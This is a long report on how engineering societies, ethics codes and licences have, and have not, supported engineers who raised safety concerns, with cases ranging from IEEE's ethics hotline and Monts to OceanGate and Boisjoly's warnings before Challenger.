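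Salvador Castro found a design defect in one of his employer's infant incubators. The company refused to fix it and fired him, and he reported the product to the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices. IEEE's board voted to support him, and he also received the Barus Award in 2001. His case was still in a Pennsylvania court in 2021. IEEE Spectrum dates the case to 1988, but that looks like an error for 1998, because Elden brought it to the Member Conduct Committee while he was a member, between 1996 and 1998.

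*An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* (Elden, 2015) lists three major cases of IEEE support from before 2005: BART, Edgerton and Castro. In all three, Elden notes, IEEE stepped in only after the employer had fired the engineer. Three cases is very few for an organization that had more than 330,000 members by the late 1990s. At least up to 2003, the BART brief was the only one IEEE had filed, although its leaders had approved several others for cases that had not yet reached the right stage.

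### The ethics hotline

IEEE opened an ethics hotline in August 1996, partly so that engineers could get help earlier. Experienced members gave advice and could refer serious cases to the Member Conduct Committee. The cases that reached IEEE's Ethics Committee in these years, most of them through the hotline, included ones about air bags, intensive-care equipment and misleading tests of silicon wafers.

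Unger (1999), in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases*, argued that societies could do much more at this stage. An employer can easily brush off a single worried engineer, but it is harder to brush off a large organisation that writes to ask about the engineer's concerns, even if the organisation takes no side. Unger thought that such a low-key approach might have helped in the air-bag and intensive-care cases, and might have benefited the employers too.

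This idea is plausible and would probably cost less than a lawsuit. But Unger also said that the committee had not carefully investigated most of its cases and did not know how most of them had turned out. A society that writes to an employer based on one phone call will sometimes back an engineer who is mistaken. It would need people to check the facts of each case, as Anderson and Verdugo did at BART, and there would be many cases a year.

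The hotline ran for about a year before IEEE's executive committee closed it. Unger, who chaired the Ethics Committee at the time, protested that the executive committee had acted on apparently unsubstantiated grounds and had given his committee no chance to present its case. A task force that the executive committee had appointed recommended reopening the hotline. The executive committee refused, and IEEE would not give Unger a copy of the task force's report. He also had to leave the room while an IEEE attorney gave the executive committee a legal opinion.

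Other services ended around the same time, including a regular ethics column in IEEE's member newspaper. Martha Sloan, a former IEEE president who chaired the Member Conduct Committee, proposed a replacement in 1998. Her service would have offered expert panels, mediation or arbitration, and advice on resolving a conflict without becoming a whistleblower. The board never voted on it.

### The 2005 rule

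Wally Read, IEEE's president in 1996, joined the Member Conduct Committee in 1998 and told it that IEEE should stay out of ethical disputes between employers and employees. IEEE merged that committee with the Ethics Committee soon afterwards, and the new Ethics and Member Conduct Committee began to follow Read's view informally. Staff screened requests before they reached the committee, and a former chair told Elden that in six years on the committee he never saw such a dispute referred to it.

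In 2005 IEEE's board wrote the practice into the committee's operations manual, with the rule that the committee "shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes". Elden asked a senior staff member whether this covered only trade-union matters such as collective bargaining, and she replied that it also covered professional and ethical disputes.

IEEE gave almost no reasons, so its side is hard to compare with its critics' account. Elden, Unger and their colleagues wrote in 2017 that the board had never published a justification in either of its main magazines, and that IEEE had not answered their repeated requests for one. Read's remark is the closest thing to a justification on record, but it states a position without explaining it. Elden could only guess that the board may have wanted to protect employers, or to avoid situations that had already become ugly by the time IEEE heard of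 them.

Elden's group also argued that the rule was invalid. Under IEEE's policies (IEEE, 2017), the constitution outranks the bylaws, which outrank the policies. Operations manuals rank below all three. The group argued that because the policies have a section on ethical support, a manual cannot take that support away.

This argument is weaker than it looks because, under IEEE's policy, members in jeopardy "may be offered assistance" only if the board or its representative thinks it warranted. The board can choose never to offer assistance, and can tell its committee not to take such cases, without contradicting the policy. Elden's proposal to amend the constitution was better, because only the members can change it.

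### The position in 2026

The rule was still in force in September 2017, when Elden, Larsen and colleagues asked IEEE to restore advice and support (*Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs*, 2017). IEEE changed its ethics procedures over the next few years, but mostly those for handling misconduct complaints. The Institute (2021), IEEE's member publication, reported that members now had five years instead of two to report a violation, and that a separate Conduct Review Committee would handle the reports. IEEE Spectrum's profile of Elden from the same year covers these reforms but does not mention IEEE restoring support for members in trouble with their employers.

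According to IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report*, complaints to its reporting service in 2026 had to be clearly connected to IEEE's own policies, operations or interests, and the service offered no legal advice. An unofficial, undated copy of the ethics committee's mission statement, *Committee Vision and Mission*, still lists "requests for support" among the matters on which the committee can start proceedings. It also bars the committee from advising anyone about a complaint, except to explain how to report misconduct.

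The 2005 restriction most likely still applies. IEEE's board could in principle help a member fired over a safety warning, but the ethics committee would not take up her dispute.

If the manager who fired her belongs to IEEE, her one indirect route might be to complain that he broke the code's rule against retaliation. IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee* describes outcomes that range from education to loss of membership. IEEE might refuse the complaint as a dispute with an employer. Even if she won, IEEE would punish the manager but wouldn't give her a job or any money.

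IEEE held its first Ethics Week in September 2026. Polavarapu's *Announcing the Inaugural IEEE Ethics Week* lists ethics in education and in public policy among the week's themes. The events include a webinar in honour of Unger, who died in 2023.

### Legal liability

A society that takes an engineer's side runs some legal risk. The employer might sue for defamation if the society calls its product dangerous, and an engineer who follows bad advice from a hotline might sue as well. The attorney's appearance before IEEE's executive committee suggests that such worries influenced the decision on the hotline, though it is unclear how much.

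A 1982 Supreme Court case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, gave societies a reason to worry about volunteers. The society (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that many states and cities have adopted as law. In the early 1970s a small company, Hydrolevel, was selling a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code covering such devices.

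He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft an enquiry to ASME about devices of the kind Hydrolevel sold. ASME's staff passed the enquiry to the chairman, who prepared the answer. The answer went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

The court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or benefited from it, because the volunteers had acted with the authority that ASME appeared to have given them. The majority reasoned that a society is in the best position to stop people from misusing its name, and that liability would give it a reason to do so.

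This might alarm a society with a hotline. Suppose a hotline volunteer hears from an engineer about a faulty air bag and writes to the manufacturer on IEEE's letterhead. If the volunteer works for a rival air-bag company, IEEE might be held liable for the letter.

But *Hydrolevel* doesn't explain IEEE's retreat very well, because IEEE opened its hotline 14 years after the ruling and voted to support Castro even later. A society can also reduce the risk by checking volunteers for conflicts of interest and requiring approval for anything sent out in its name. A brief like the one in the BART case, which was about principles and accused nobody, carries very little of this risk. Fear of liability is therefore a poor reason to stay out of every dispute with an employer, though it may be a good reason to run a hotline carefully.

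### Members who are managers

The other common explanation is that many of a society's members, and especially its officers, are managers or depend on them. The historian Edwin Layton made this case in *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971). In the early twentieth century, reformers such as Morris Cooke, who ran Philadelphia's public works, tried to free the engineering societies from the influence of utilities and other large companies. They made some progress but had largely failed by the end of the 1920s.

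Layton thought the problem came from engineers' careers. Successful engineers usually became managers, so the people with the most prestige in a society, and the time and money to run it, tended to see disputes as an employer would. Young engineers who hoped for promotion had little reason to object. In *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society*, Elden makes a similar argument about his own society, saying that business members have led it and its predecessors since 1912.

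ASME had a similar dispute in the 1970s, which the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader described in his column *ASME Engineers Facing Off*. By 1972, members worried about the ill effects of technology had built up a technology and society division. Some engineers then presented case studies at an ASME ethics conference, including one about a Californian transit system, and named the companies involved. The society's leaders, who had already tried and failed to abolish the division, now wanted to downgrade it. Nader openly sided with the division, so his column is better evidence that the dispute happened than of which side was right.

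The BART case fits Layton's explanation well, since CSPE's members included employees of the firms that the Diablo Chapter was criticising. The evidence about IEEE is more circumstantial. Its board included people from industry, but the board still approved the BART brief and voted to support Edgerton and Castro. A society with managers in it can therefore support dissenting engineers, but that support probably depends on a few determined people like Unger and Elden. IEEE removed both of them from its ethics committees in the late 1990s.

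A more respectable reason a society might decline to help is that managers are members too, so a dispute over a dismissal may set one member against another. If the society can't find out who is right, staying neutral can seem fair, but the engineer has usually lost her job already, and neutrality does nothing to change that.

### The OceanGate letter

Members of a society can sometimes issue a warning without waiting for its leaders. A letter dated 27 March 2018 warned Stockton Rush, chief executive of the American company OceanGate, that the company's experimental approach could end in catastrophe. OceanGate was planning to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull.

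The letter came from members of the Marine Technology Society's committee on crewed submersibles, led by its chairman, Will Kohnen. More than three dozen people signed it, including explorers, oceanographers and executives of other submersible companies. It is often credited to the society, a body for ocean engineers and scientists, but the signers spoke only for themselves. They objected that OceanGate's marketing implied Titan would meet an independent safety standard when the company had no apparent plan to have the vessel assessed, and they urged Rush to have an outside body witness the tests.

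They wrote more than five years before the accident, and Rush had good reason to respect their judgement. He telephoned Kohnen and told him that industry standards were stifling innovation. OceanGate went ahead without the independent assessment. Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board, including Rush.

The letter did not take up the case of David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, whom the company had fired that January after he wrote a critical inspection report. Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles such whistleblower complaints. OceanGate sued him, and he eventually dropped his complaint.

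The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in its August 2025 report that the deaths were preventable. It mainly blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and found that the company had used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. It also listed an ineffective whistleblower process among the causes and criticised OSHA's slow handling of Lochridge's complaint. The investigators thought earlier government intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its plans.

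## What legal weight do a licence and a code carry for a dissenting engineer?

IEEE's lawyers wanted the court in the BART case to treat an engineer's duty to the public as a limit on the employer's power to fire. The case settled before a judge ruled on that, but courts elsewhere have heard similar arguments from a doctor, an accountant and other engineers. Such claims have fared better when based on state rules than on professional ideals, but most engineers lack the licence that would let them invoke those rules.

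### The public-policy exception

Most American employees work "at will", so their employers can dismiss them at any time, with or without a reason. Courts in most states make an exception for dismissals that violate clear public policy. The exception began with a 1959 case in which a union's business agent named Petermann said the union had fired him for refusing to lie to a committee of legislators. A California appeals court let him sue because the judges thought the law against perjury would work less well if employers could fire people for obeying it.

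According to the Colorado Supreme Court's *Martin Marietta Corp. v. Lorenz* (1992), only six states had considered such claims by 1975, the year IEEE filed its brief, and four had allowed them. Thirty-seven jurisdictions allowed them by 1992.

Paul Lorenz, the engineer who brought the Colorado case, worked for Martin Marietta on equipment for the space shuttle. He told his superiors that the testing planned for the external fuel tank was inadequate. When a company official told him to change the minutes of a meeting with NASA, he refused, and his supervisor warned him to "start playing ball with management". He later refused to write a report vouching for materials that he thought the company had not tested enough. In July 1975 Martin Marietta laid him off, citing a lack of work, although he was extremely busy. This is Lorenz's account. The appeal judges had to assume it was true because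 the trial judge had ended the case before the company presented its own.

Colorado's test for such a claim has four steps, which the state Supreme Court repeated in *Moreno v. Circle K Stores, Inc* in June 2026. An employee has to show roughly the following.

1. The employer told her to do something illegal, or stopped her from performing a public duty or using an important right at work.
2. The employer's order would violate a specific statute on public health, safety or welfare, or undermine some other clearly expressed public policy.
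3. The employer fired her because she refused.
4. The employer knew, or should have known, that she refused because she reasonably believed the order was unlawful or contrary to her public duty.

Lorenz met the second requirement without a licence or a code, by relying on a federal statute that makes it a crime to lie to a government agency. He had to prove that his employer wanted him to deceive NASA about the fuel tank, but not that the tank was dangerous. The court ordered a new trial more than 16 years after he lost his job.

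If an engineer warns her managers but nobody asks her to lie, her legal case is harder to make. She needs another source of public policy to support it, and a professional code is the obvious candidate.

### Grace Pierce's oath

In 1975 Grace Pierce was the only physician on a team at Ortho Pharmaceutical developing a liquid form of loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, for infants, children and old people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety was in dispute. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the existing formula, apparently because the marketing division wanted them to.

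Pierce told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath, in which doctors promise never to do harm. He took her off the project. She resigned, believing she was being demoted, and sued Ortho. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the company had dismissed her over the dispute.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted the public-policy exception and held that a professional code may express public policy "in certain instances". A code that served only the profession's own interests would probably not qualify. The judges also accepted that professionals have a special duty to follow their recognised codes, and that this duty may require them to refuse an employer's orders.

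Pierce still lost. The majority found the oath too general to forbid research that could not reach patients without permission from the Food and Drug Administration. She had called saccharin controversial but had not claimed that it was harmful. The majority thought "chaos" would follow if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether research continued. They would have seen the case very differently if the agency had refused permission and Ortho had still insisted on testing the drug on people.

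Justice Morris Pashman agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a trial. He cited more detailed codes, including the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, under which doctors should stay out of experiments on people unless satisfied that the hazards are predictable. The majority replied, correctly, that Pierce had not relied on those codes. That was rather harsh, since the court was only now announcing that a code could support such a claim.

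An engineer who relied only on the duty to "hold paramount" public safety would have much the same problem, because that clause is about as general as a promise never to do harm. A rule about what to do when a manager overrules a safety judgement would help her more, because it requires a specific action. She might also have an advantage over Pierce, because many engineered products go on sale without prior agency approval, and she could argue that no regulator reviewed her employer's decision before it affected the public.

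In 2014 New Jersey's top court rejected a claim under the state's whistleblower statute because the claim relied on a code that did not bind the employer. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Upholds Appellate Division's Decision to Toss Whistleblower Suit*, a nurse called James Hitesman had complained to his managers, and then to several boards of health, about what he described as an epidemic in a nursing home. His profession's code applied to him but not to the nursing home. IEEE's brief for the BART engineers had the same weakness.

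The same statute was more useful to people whose job is to look for danger. *NJ Supreme Court to Decide Extent of CEPA Whistleblower Protections* (Kreizman, 2014) describes the case of Joel Lippman, a company doctor who said that the medical-device maker Ethicon had dismissed him for urging it to recall products he thought dangerous. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the court refused to exclude such "watchdog" employees from the statute merely because they had raised the problem as part of their work. That matters for safety engineers because nearly every warning they give is part of their work.

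### Diana Mariani's rule

Diana Mariani was a certified public accountant at Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado, a health insurer. She testified that she objected to several of its accounting practices, and that her supervisor then told her to find concrete benefits in a planned merger with the Blue Cross companies in New Mexico and Nevada or lose her job. She said she couldn't find any because both companies were insolvent. The insurer dismissed her in February 1991 and called it a restructuring.

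Mariani relied on a State Board of Accountancy rule that forbids accountants to knowingly misrepresent facts or to subordinate their judgement to others. Her employer argued that ethical codes were too variable and ill-defined to give employers fair notice. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996) and sent her claim back for a new trial.

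They limited which rules in a code count. A rule must serve the public rather than the profession, deal with more than technical or administrative matters, and clearly state what the professional must or must not do. Judges must also weigh the public interest in the rule against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

The opinion refers to "professional ethical codes" in general, but the rule that bound Mariani came from a state board that the legislature had told to regulate accountants, and the board could discipline her for breaking it. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether a private society's code would be enough on its own.

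Courts in other states had split on whether public policy could come from sources other than statutes and constitutions. In its 1996 survey, the Colorado court listed California, Kentucky and Wisconsin among the states that accepted only those two sources, while Missouri, New Hampshire and Vermont, like New Jersey, also accepted others. So the BART engineers could hardly have relied on a society's code alone if they had brought their case in California twenty years later. The 2026 Colorado decision confirms that ethical codes may still support a claim, but it did not test any code because the case concerned a shop worker's right to defend herself against a robber.

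IEEE's code would probably meet Colorado's public-purpose requirement but have trouble meeting its clarity requirement, because it doesn't specify whom members should tell about a danger. A state board's rule that names the employer and the proper authorities is clearer and is backed by state authority.

### David Monts

David Monts lost his dispute with the university that employed him, even though he had a licence and a written duty. He was an electrical engineer in the buildings department of the University of New Orleans, a public university, from 1991. According to Unger (2003), in *Judges Versus Engineers*, he objected when managers deleted fire alarms from the plans for new offices and left out emergency exit lights elsewhere. He also objected to a design with too little protection against overloaded circuits. These shortcuts broke state building codes. When the department's director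 repeatedly ignored him, he took the problems to the university's lawyers.

In July 1996, just before another meeting with the lawyers, the university told Monts it was dismissing him for a negative attitude and for disrupting staff meetings. His personnel file contained eight commendations and no complaints. John Parnon, the architect who supervised him, had signed the dismissal letter. Parnon later prepared a statement in which he praised Monts and said his superiors had ordered him to sign the letter, but he declined to sign the statement, and the trial judge disregarded it.

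The trial judge dismissed the case in April 2001 without a trial. He found no good evidence that the managers knew Monts had gone to the lawyers, and ruled that Louisiana has no public-policy exception. By the appeal, Monts had dropped his claims under that exception and under the state's whistleblower law. That left his claim that a public employer had violated his right to free speech, which an engineer at a private company could not have brought.

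He also lost his appeal, *David A. Monts Versus Board of Supervisors of Louisiana State University*, in the Louisiana Fourth Circuit Court of Appeal. The judges gave two main reasons. They did not think the alleged violations were major matters of public safety, and they saw his complaints as those of a "disgruntled employee" because almost all of them had stayed inside his department.

The first reason is hard to defend, because missing fire alarms can kill people and the judges instead mentioned wire sizes, levelling and plumbing. Unger reports that the judges copied that passage word for word from the university's brief, and that Monts had never raised plumbing.

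Unger calls the second reason a catch-22. Engineers are usually told to settle problems inside the organisation first, yet the court treated Monts's restraint as a sign that the public had no stake in the matter. This objection is partly answered by the fact that he could have gone to an outside authority once the director had ignored him. The judges noted that he could have complained to the State Board of Ethics, and NSPE's Board of Ethical Review had already held that officials who ignore a danger are not the "proper authorities". But it was sensible to go to the university's lawyers first, and Monts lost his job before they had done anything.

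Ivor van Heerden, another scientist at a public university in Louisiana, did better with public criticism. He had blamed shoddy levee work by the Army Corps of Engineers for the flooding after Hurricane Katrina, and said that Louisiana State University fired him for fear of losing federal money. In 2011 a federal judge rejected the university's argument that he had been speaking as an employee, but dismissed several of his other claims (Claims Journal, 2011). Whether someone spoke as an employee matters more now than it did for Monts, because in 2006 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

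Professional societies supported Monts. The Louisiana Engineering Society endorsed his case and gave him $100, and NSPE filed a brief asking the state's supreme court to hear it. That court refused in May 2002, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused that November (*Monts v. Board of Supervisors of Louisiana State University*, 2002). By then he had spent more than $140,000 on legal costs, and the university wanted about $5,000 more from him. He also received the Barus Award.

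### What a licence adds

A licensed engineer can sometimes avoid the courts by refusing to seal a plan. This power can extend beyond buildings. According to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued several licensing boards, cities in North Carolina can't use red-light cameras until an engineer has sealed the plan that sets the timing of the yellow lights.

Board rules may also turn an ethical duty into a legal one. Louisiana can discipline a licensed engineer who ignores its rule on overruled safety judgements. If a company fires an engineer for telling the fire marshal about missing alarms, she can argue that it punished her for obeying the law. A similar argument worked for Petermann and Mariani.

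Her argument would be fairly strong in Colorado and probably hopeless in Louisiana, whose courts have rejected the exception. Neither Lorenz's appeal nor Monts's tested her argument, because Lorenz relied on a fraud statute and Monts appealed only on free speech grounds.

The risk of losing her licence can help an engineer refuse. She can tell her manager that sealing the drawings might end her career, which sounds less like a personal quarrel than saying she disapproves of them. The risk also gives her a selfish reason to do the right thing, which may be more dependable than courage.

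But a licence also gives other people a way to attack a dissenting engineer. The State of Louisiana's *La. Admin. Code tit. 46 § LXI-2503* requires licensed engineers to include all relevant information in their professional reports, and to testify as experts only on matters they know well enough. These are good rules, but they also let an employer or a rival who dislikes a warning complain to the licensing board that she left something out. The board can do more harm to her career than an employer who fires her, because it can stop her from doing any work that needs a licence.

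### Engineers outside the licensing system

Because of the industrial exemption, most of this doesn't apply to engineers at manufacturers and aerospace companies. Their employers don't need an engineer's seal on a turbine blade or a rocket part, so an engineer can't delay the work by withholding one. If she has no licence, the board's reporting rule doesn't bind her, and she can't claim that the company fired her for obeying it. She may still have a duty under a society's code, but courts have been least willing to enforce that kind of rule against an employer.

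The dissenting engineer is left with statutes that apply to everyone. Lorenz could use the law against lying to the government because his employer's customer was NASA. An engineer at a kitchen appliance company might have no government customer, and would then need to find a product-safety law that her employer had asked her to break.

An engineer in an exempt job can still choose to get a licence. She would then presumably have to follow the board's rules, and could cite them if the company dismissed her. But she couldn't stop the product by refusing to seal it, and she would be risking her licence in a job that doesn't require one.

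### Licensing boards against critics

Licensing boards have also used their powers against people who criticised engineering in public. Mats Järlström, who has a degree in electrical engineering but no licence, spent months studying the timing of yellow lights after a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught his wife in 2013. In 2014 he emailed the state's engineering board about it and described himself as an engineer, according to Vice's *Oregon Unconstitutionally Fined a Man $500 for Saying 'I am an Engineer'*. After a two-year investigation, the board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reported that he faced further fines and up to a year in jail if he continued to critique traffic lights.

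In December 2018 a federal magistrate judge ruled that the board had violated Järlström's right to free speech. She permanently barred it from enforcing the rules it had used against him, according to Reason's *Oregon Engineer Has a First Amendment Right to Call Himself an Engineer*. The Institute of Transportation Engineers adopted his recommendations in 2020, according to the Institute for Justice, which had represented him.

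The ruling left the core of the licensing system intact. NSPE's *Federal Court Ruling Preserves Professional Engineer Designation* stresses that in Oregon only licensed people may practise engineering professionally or call themselves "professional engineers".

Wayne Nutt spent more than 37 years as an engineer, mostly at DuPont in North Carolina, and never needed a licence because the industrial exemption covered him. After he retired, he agreed to be an expert witness for his son, a lawyer, in a case about a drainage pipe that had allegedly flooded some homes. He calculated how much water the pipe could carry. When the other side's lawyers questioned him, he said he had never held a licence. The state board then investigated him for practising without one, which is a crime in North Carolina.

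The board's attorney said that any testimony requiring engineering knowledge needs a licence. Nutt's lawyers at the Institute for Justice pointed out that he had therefore been free to design pipes for DuPont without a licence but needed one to talk about them in retirement. A federal district court ruled in his favour in 2023, and the Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Hands Free-Speech Victory to Retired Engineer* says the ruling covers the law itself as well as the board's letters to him. It is unclear whether the board appealed.

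Charles Marohn worked as a civil engineer in Minnesota and later founded Strong Towns, a group that campaigns against wasteful road building and dangerous streets. He had an engineering licence except for about two years. *Strong Towns Takes Licensing Challenges to Court* (Brasuell, 2021) reports that in 2015 another engineer complained to the state's licensing board about his writing, citing a rule against acts that may diminish public confidence in the profession. The board found no violation.

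Marohn missed a licence renewal in 2018 and didn't notice until June 2020. Minnesota's licensing board reinstated him, but a second engineer had already complained that he was still calling himself a professional engineer. In *Can an Engineer Speak Out for Reform?* (2026), Marohn writes that he had done no engineering work since 2012 and that the board's committee asked mostly about his talks and podcasts. An administrative law judge recommended discipline in May 2022, according to the board's *Order Granting Summary Disposition*. The board censured him and fined him $1,500.

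On 19 August 2026, federal judge Nancy Brasel ruled that Minnesota had violated the First Amendment by applying its restriction to Marohn's public speech. He may now call himself a professional engineer, according to *Judge rules Strong Town's Charles Marohn can legally call himself a professional* (Nesterak, 2026). No news of an appeal had emerged by 30 November, when Marohn wrote about the dispute as a past event in *What Is Professional Licensing Supposed to Protect?* (2026).

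The boards say these rules protect the public from people who falsely claim to be competent. This defence has some force, because most people can't check an engineer's calculations and have to rely on the title. If anyone could call themselves a professional engineer, the title would soon become meaningless, which would also hurt licensed dissenters.

The defence is strongest against Marohn, who was claiming a title he didn't hold at the time, and weakest against Nutt, who told everyone he had no licence. In Järlström's case, the board wanted to reserve the word "engineer" for licensed people, but most engineers in Oregon have no licence, so the word alone could hardly have misled anyone into thinking he had one.

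None of the three had endangered the public with a bad design. A board could have handled the problem of titles more simply by asking Marohn to correct his biography and leaving Nutt's credentials to the judge in the drainage case.

Marohn says that many licensed engineers agree with him in private but will not say so publicly. Strong Towns invented a pen name, R. Moses, for those who wanted to write for it. Marohn is not a neutral witness, but these engineers' fear of speaking out is reasonable. He doesn't need his licence to earn a living, and an organisation supported him through six years of litigation, but few practising engineers have either advantage.

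### What the law protects

The victories of Järlström, Nutt and Marohn against state boards support the view that a person needs no licence to criticise engineering in public. But the First Amendment restrains only governments, so a private employer can still fire an engineer for what she says about its products.

Professional standing helps in a dispute with an employer. In 1974 Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected a claim by Geary, a US Steel salesman who had told management that a new product was dangerous, partly because he was not qualified to make technical judgements and had made "a nuisance of himself". An employer would find it harder to dismiss a licensed engineer's warning as unqualified. But Pierce was a physician who ran a major section of Ortho's medical research, and she lost because other qualified people disagreed with her. Credentials show that someone is qualified to give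 an opinion, but they don't give a court a reason to prefer it to a colleague's.

The lift engineer whose two test brakes failed would probably lose for the same reason if her company fired her only for objecting. Her managers could say that the test rig was faulty and that their decision was technically reasonable. Her case would be much stronger if a manager told her to write that both brakes had passed, and a statute or board rule forbade her to do so. The judge would then have to decide whether the company had ordered her to falsify a report, and could leave other engineers to decide whether the brake was safe. A careful lawyer might therefore advise her to record both failures in the test report and see whether anyone asks her to remove them.

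## What institutional support did Roger Boisjoly have, and when did it come?

Roger Boisjoly had almost no professional backing when he tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He had no engineering licence, which most aerospace engineers don't need. No engineering society seems to have spoken up for him before the launch or in the months after it. He received his first honours in 1987 and the best known, a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), in 1988.

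### The O-rings and the July 1985 memo

Boisjoly was a mechanical engineer at Morton Thiokol in Utah, which made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. Hot gas that escaped past both rings could destroy the shuttle. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, from December 1982 NASA classed the O-rings as a part without a backup whose failure could kill the crew.

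After a flight in January 1985, Boisjoly inspected the used boosters and found jet-black grease between the two O-rings, a sign that gas had blown past the first ring. The O-rings on that flight were at about 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. He suspected the cold, because cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. He later compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

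That July, Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering (Online Ethics Center), warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order" (McDonough, 2021, *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*). Thiokol set up a task force, partly on his recommendation, but paperwork and purchasing delays slowed it, according to an obituary excerpted in Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* (2012).

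At this point he had no licence, no society was defending him, and nobody had given him a prize or taught his case. He might have had a written duty under an engineering society's code of ethics, but it is unclear whether he belonged to a society that had one. He had a good reputation inside the company, which had promoted him over supervisors with more than 20 years' service.

Boisjoly had sometimes won earlier disputes with a good argument alone. In *Engineering Ethics*, a talk he gave at MIT in about 1989, he described a temporary job at Garrett AiResearch in 1977. He calculated that a beam meant to hold a 50,000-pound heat exchanger would fail during assembly and might kill someone. He had a bachelor's degree in a department where most people had doctorates, and his supervisor and the chief engineer had a balsa-wood model built overnight to prove him wrong. When they loaded it, the model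 rolled over at the critical load. About a week later they offered him a permanent job.

Garrett could settle the question in a day with some balsa wood, but Thiokol had no test that quick for a cold booster joint. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October 1985 to get data on how quickly the rubber sprang back, and they still didn't have enough when they needed it.

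### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida would fall to about 22°F overnight and reach only about 26°F by the planned launch time. They discussed this with NASA in two conference calls. In the second, which began at about 8:45 p.m. Florida time, Boisjoly explained why the cold might keep the O-rings from sealing in time.

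Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on an October flight, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

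Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Jerry Mason, the senior vice-president who ran the Utah operation, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson put a pad of paper in front of the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the blackened grease. The managers responded with cold stares, according to Boisjoly's account on the Online Ethics Center site, and both men gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, rejoined the call and read NASA a list of reasons for launching.

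The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

Boisjoly had enough legitimacy that night for both NASA and Thiokol to let him make his case, and nobody told him that the decision was none of his business. He also had a fair amount of credibility, since Lund had made the engineers' view the company's formal recommendation. But the standard of proof then changed. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly, and that on this occasion its staff found themselves trying to prove it would fail.

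The engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them had held, and Boisjoly agreed. Boisjoly had good evidence that the launch was more dangerous than usual, which should have been enough to delay it, but no evidence could have met the standard the managers were now applying.

### Would a licence or a code have helped?

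Boisjoly came to think that a licence might have helped. He told the MIT audience that civil engineers had a code of ethics and "backing" that aerospace engineers lacked. If he had held a licence, he said, he hoped he would have gone further and threatened the managers with his code.

He was only half right about the code. By 1986 an engineer without a licence could take on a duty to "hold paramount" public safety by joining a society that had adopted those words. With a licence, he could also have said that a state board might punish him for going along with the launch.

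But the discussions already included a registered professional engineer, the boss of both Boisjoly and Thompson. According to Boisjoly, their boss said nothing in the meetings before the launch or to the Commission afterwards. His silence shows that a licence doesn't guarantee an engineer will speak up, though one case doesn't show that licences are useless.

A threat might not have moved Mason either. Boisjoly believed that Mason was looking for support from the other managers, and would have packed his briefcase and gone home if any one of them had said he didn't want to launch. If so, the launch depended on three vice-presidents, and a junior colleague's licence might have made little difference to them.

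The more useful part of a code would probably have been the instruction to notify someone else. When Kilminster read out the case for launching, Boisjoly disagreed but stayed silent. He told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he saw no point in doing more. Under NSPE's rule, engineers whose judgement is overruled owe the public more than that. The rule would have given Boisjoly a reason to say on the open line that the engineers still objected.

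The Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know the engineers still opposed the launch, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. None of those people were on the telephone call. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at Marshall, acknowledged that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level. To carry out the duty effectively, Boisjoly would have had to work out that the warning had stopped with Reinartz, find a more senior official late at night and persuade him to listen, which few engineers would have managed with or without an ethics code.

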